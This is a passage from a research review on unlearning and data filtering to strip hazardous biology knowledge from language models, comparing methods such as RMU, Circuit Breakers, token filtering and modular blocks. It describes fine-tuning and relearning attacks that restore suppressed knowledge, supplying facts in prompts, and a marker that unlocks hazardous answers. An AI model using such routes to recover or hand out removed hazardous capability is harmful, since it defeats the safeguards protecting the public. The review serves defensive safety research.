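which is 1 at $x=2$ and 0 at $x=1$ and $x=3$. If the model gives its hazardous answer only when $g(x)=1$, deleting these three units removes that answer and leaves the output on benign text unchanged. The example is generous, because in a real network the same units would probably do other work too.

Failing to find a clean edit doesn't show that training can't separate the knowledge either. An edit starts from weights already trained on mixed text, while a new training run can produce quite different weights. The lower bound for image generators, for instance, takes the existing model's activations as given.

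Conversely, if training can produce a model with the benign knowledge but not the dangerous knowledge, then so can editing an existing model, but only in the trivial sense that replacing all its weights with the new model's counts as an edit. The practical question is whether an edit can do this with much less compute than retraining.

### Hidden losses after an edit

The best recent edits brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to chance and lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that such benchmarks miss. They had a language model pick keywords from forget-set passages and write harmless open-ended questions about them, then discarded any question that the forget set could help answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer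 or gibberish.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Average grade on adjacent questions | Answers graded 1, after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 |
| NPO with retain training | 53.5 → 53.6 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers (LLMU) | 53.5 → 51.2 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 53.5 → 51.6 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 |

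RMU targeted WMDP's biology text, while the other three methods targeted 50 harmful examples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. Before unlearning, no answer scored a 1. After RMU, the model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions that the edited models would fail. The RMU model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of the questions this search produced. The search kept only questions that had already drawn gibberish, so this figure does not measure how often the model fails in general. But the original model answered almost all of these questions well, which shows that the losses extend beyond the material closest to the forget set.

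Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. This restored its grades on the adjacent questions, but 10% of its answers to the forget set's prompts became harmful again. When they instead trained it to match the original model's outputs on the same benign questions, 90% became harmful, so most of the harmful knowledge had evidently remained after unlearning. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again kept harmful answers at zero, but each new search found more questions that the model failed.

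These results are stronger evidence against the four methods tested than against editing in general. Three of them used only 817 questions about common misconceptions as a retain set, and RMU used general Wikipedia text, so the training did little to protect adjacent knowledge. Ko and colleagues did not test CIR or the other methods that avoid what hazardous texts have in common. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that also process images.

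### Leaving text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on dual-use biology and some without. They compiled a list of key terms from WMDP's hazardous biology papers and dropped documents that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to 5%.

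Models can guess many WMDP answers by comparing the options, so O'Brien and colleagues also scored each option without showing the model the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but Circuit Breakers suppressed the knowledge more. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension.

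The effect on adjacent knowledge is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but they left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with WMDP, so their tests could have missed virology losses like those RMU caused.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the model's margin over guessing, with no significant drop on any benign test. Stricter filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if the same documents teach both hazardous and ordinary science. The unfiltered model scored only about 9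 points above chance, so the experiment gives little indication of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

A model can learn something unwanted from a mostly harmless document. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted occasional French phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this case as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the adjacent subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to mark medical tokens. They then either let the model see those tokens without training it to predict them, or hid them from the model.

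Filtering tokens removed less adjacent knowledge than filtering documents. Among 521-million-parameter models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at predicting biology papers. Token filtering also had a greater effect on medical knowledge in larger models. The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions.

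This is good evidence that training can separate two neighbouring subjects. But medicine and biology probably differ more in vocabulary and sources than dangerous and ordinary virology do, so they are easier for a classifier to distinguish.

### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Filters fail when they miss hazardous text, and selective gradient masking is meant to tolerate such misses. Shilov and colleagues used the method to train a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, then set the reserved parameters to zero to remove the targeted knowledge. They compared the result with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

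The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On general knowledge, it performed like an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. On the adjacent subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at these subjects than no filter. Models apparently learn some medicine and chemistry from biology articles, so no method that withholds those articles can avoid this loss entirely.

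When Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from their smaller bilingual model, the method tolerated many missed labels. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, yet after removal the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied a related method to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added four small blocks to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Virology text always trained the virology blocks, but in the main experiment it trained the shared parameters only about half the time. Switching off a subject's blocks removes the model's knowledge of that subject.

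One such model, with 800 million parameters, closely matched five separately filtered models that together took five times as much compute to train. When only half the text had labels, it removed knowledge of the subjects much better than filtering did. Its loss on those subjects equaled that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered models.

In experiments on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the performance gap between models trained without certain subjects and ordinary models widened with size on those subjects, but stayed small on the rest. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn a subject's content, which other text does not supply. If so, subjects become easier to separate as models grow. However, the two largest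 sizes had only one run each, and all the results are prediction losses, not answers to questions.

Their blocks hold whole subjects, so switching off virology removes ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind. They propose leaving the blocks on for trusted users and off for everyone else. This avoids having to separate the two kinds, but most users lose both. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the knowledge being removed overlaps substantially with knowledge worth keeping.

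There is little public evidence from models at commercial scale. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a report that filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

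### Relearning

Further training should restore knowledge that a model has suppressed faster than it teaches a model a subject it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that even a little further training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid Circuit Breakers, but it did not raise the hazardous biology scores of models trained on filtered data.

Training on the removed subject itself gives less consistent results. *DETER* (2026), which also targeted medicine, compared filtering with suppression, in which pretraining pushes the model away from predicting medical text. Except in the first row, the table shows how much text on the removed subject it took to bring a model's loss back to that of an unfiltered model.

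| Study | Removal method | Tokens of further training |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering | Resisted about 300 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 million |
| | Weak filter | 85 million |
| | Strict filter, or masking | 92 million |
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Suppression | 2.09 million |

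These studies used different texts and measures, but the range for filtering alone, from 0.10 million to 92 million tokens, is wide enough to need explaining. One possible explanation is that *DETER* measured loss on medical papers from PubMed. If its unfiltered model had seen few papers in that format, a little practice with the format could close much of the gap without teaching the filtered model much medicine. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which all share a format, so their models could not close the gap this way. A return to the old loss does not show that dangerous abilities have returned, and resistance to relearning on one measure may not carry over to another.

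### Inferring what is missing

The most serious objection to separability, which applies to both edits and training, comes from Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025). In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, they argue that harmful capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless facts. A model that has lost one route for making a dangerous chemical might work out another from the general chemistry it kept. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which draw on many facts, so there is no single place to remove them from.

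*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the argument precise for simple facts. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows, $U$ the set that a method removes, and $\Omega(S)$ everything that follows from a set of facts $S$ by given rules. The method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U).$$

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a harmless example. After unlearning, a model became unsure whether the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it was still more confident that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. Anyone who asks for these two facts can deduce the removed one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark for such leaks, including those where a fact survives under another name for the same thing.

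To block a conclusion, a method must remove at least one premise from every derivation of it. If ten derivations share no premises with one another, it must remove at least ten facts, all of which may be harmless and useful. If all ten depend on the same specialised step, removing that step is enough. How much the objection matters therefore depends on whether dangerous projects have such bottlenecks.

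There is some reason to think dangerous knowledge can be separated from benign knowledge, since much practical science depends on details that people discovered by experiment and could not have deduced from a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without knowing any particular fact.

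A bottleneck for one model may not be a bottleneck for a better reasoner, though, because $\Omega$ grows as a model becomes able to follow longer chains of inference or design its own experiments. To remove a scientific result from a model, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes also removing all paraphrases, intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it. For dangerous virology, this could mean removing a good deal of what is in ordinary textbooks.

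The training experiments don't settle the question because they used small models and measured text prediction or short factual answers, which require little inference. Barez and colleagues offer an argument but report no experiment in which a model rebuilt a removed capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

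### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if that fact has been removed from its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect removal therefore cannot control what a model does, and that developers will still need to filter its inputs and outputs.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each paired with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts.

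They reply that if a search tool can find the passage, a person can find it too, so the model may add little. This is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a system that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which many people couldn't do themselves. The same ability can help a company that runs its own model, because the company could filter dual-use material out of the training data and give trusted users access to it through a database.

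### How narrowly to define the hazard

All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as hazardous, and nothing inside the model determines the answer. Barez and colleagues point out that details of a software vulnerability help a defender as much as an attacker, so the danger depends on who is asking. A filter that checks only the document has no information about who is asking. Barez and colleagues also expect developers to revise their targets repeatedly as people discover new ways to cause harm.

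Even with a fixed definition, the labels are unreliable. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was benign. Chen and colleagues' best classifier on artificial test documents was a large model prompted with a written definition of harm. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data.

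Defining the hazard broadly makes it easier to remove, but more useful knowledge is lost with it. If the hazard is all of virology, labelling is simple, separate blocks can hold the subject, and the model has little left from which to rebuild the dangerous part. But the model also loses everything useful that virologists know. If the hazard is a handful of laboratory procedures, leaving them out of the training data should remove almost nothing useful, even if they would have shared every direction with ordinary virology. However, these procedures are hard to find in billions of documents, and the model still has all the surrounding science, so it has less to infer or relearn to recover them.

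Narrow removal could still be worthwhile if it makes misuse harder. The fine-tuning attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. Obtaining suitable text may be harder, since producing WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000. Someone expert enough to assemble text on real weapons also has less need of the model. Removal would therefore hinder people with little training more than it would a well-funded laboratory.

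Barez and colleagues also worry that a model without hazardous knowledge might fail to recognise danger, such as a security flaw in code. Rathi and Radford's results ease one version of this worry, since their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. But refusing a whole subject is much easier than spotting a subtle flaw, so the worry about code remains.

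Some researchers would restrict access to hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses suppression. It trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model inserts the marker for approved users, and a user who types it into a prompt gets a refusal. This approach avoids the problem of overlap because the model keeps all its knowledge. It offers no protection once the weights are public, since anyone running the model can insert the marker.
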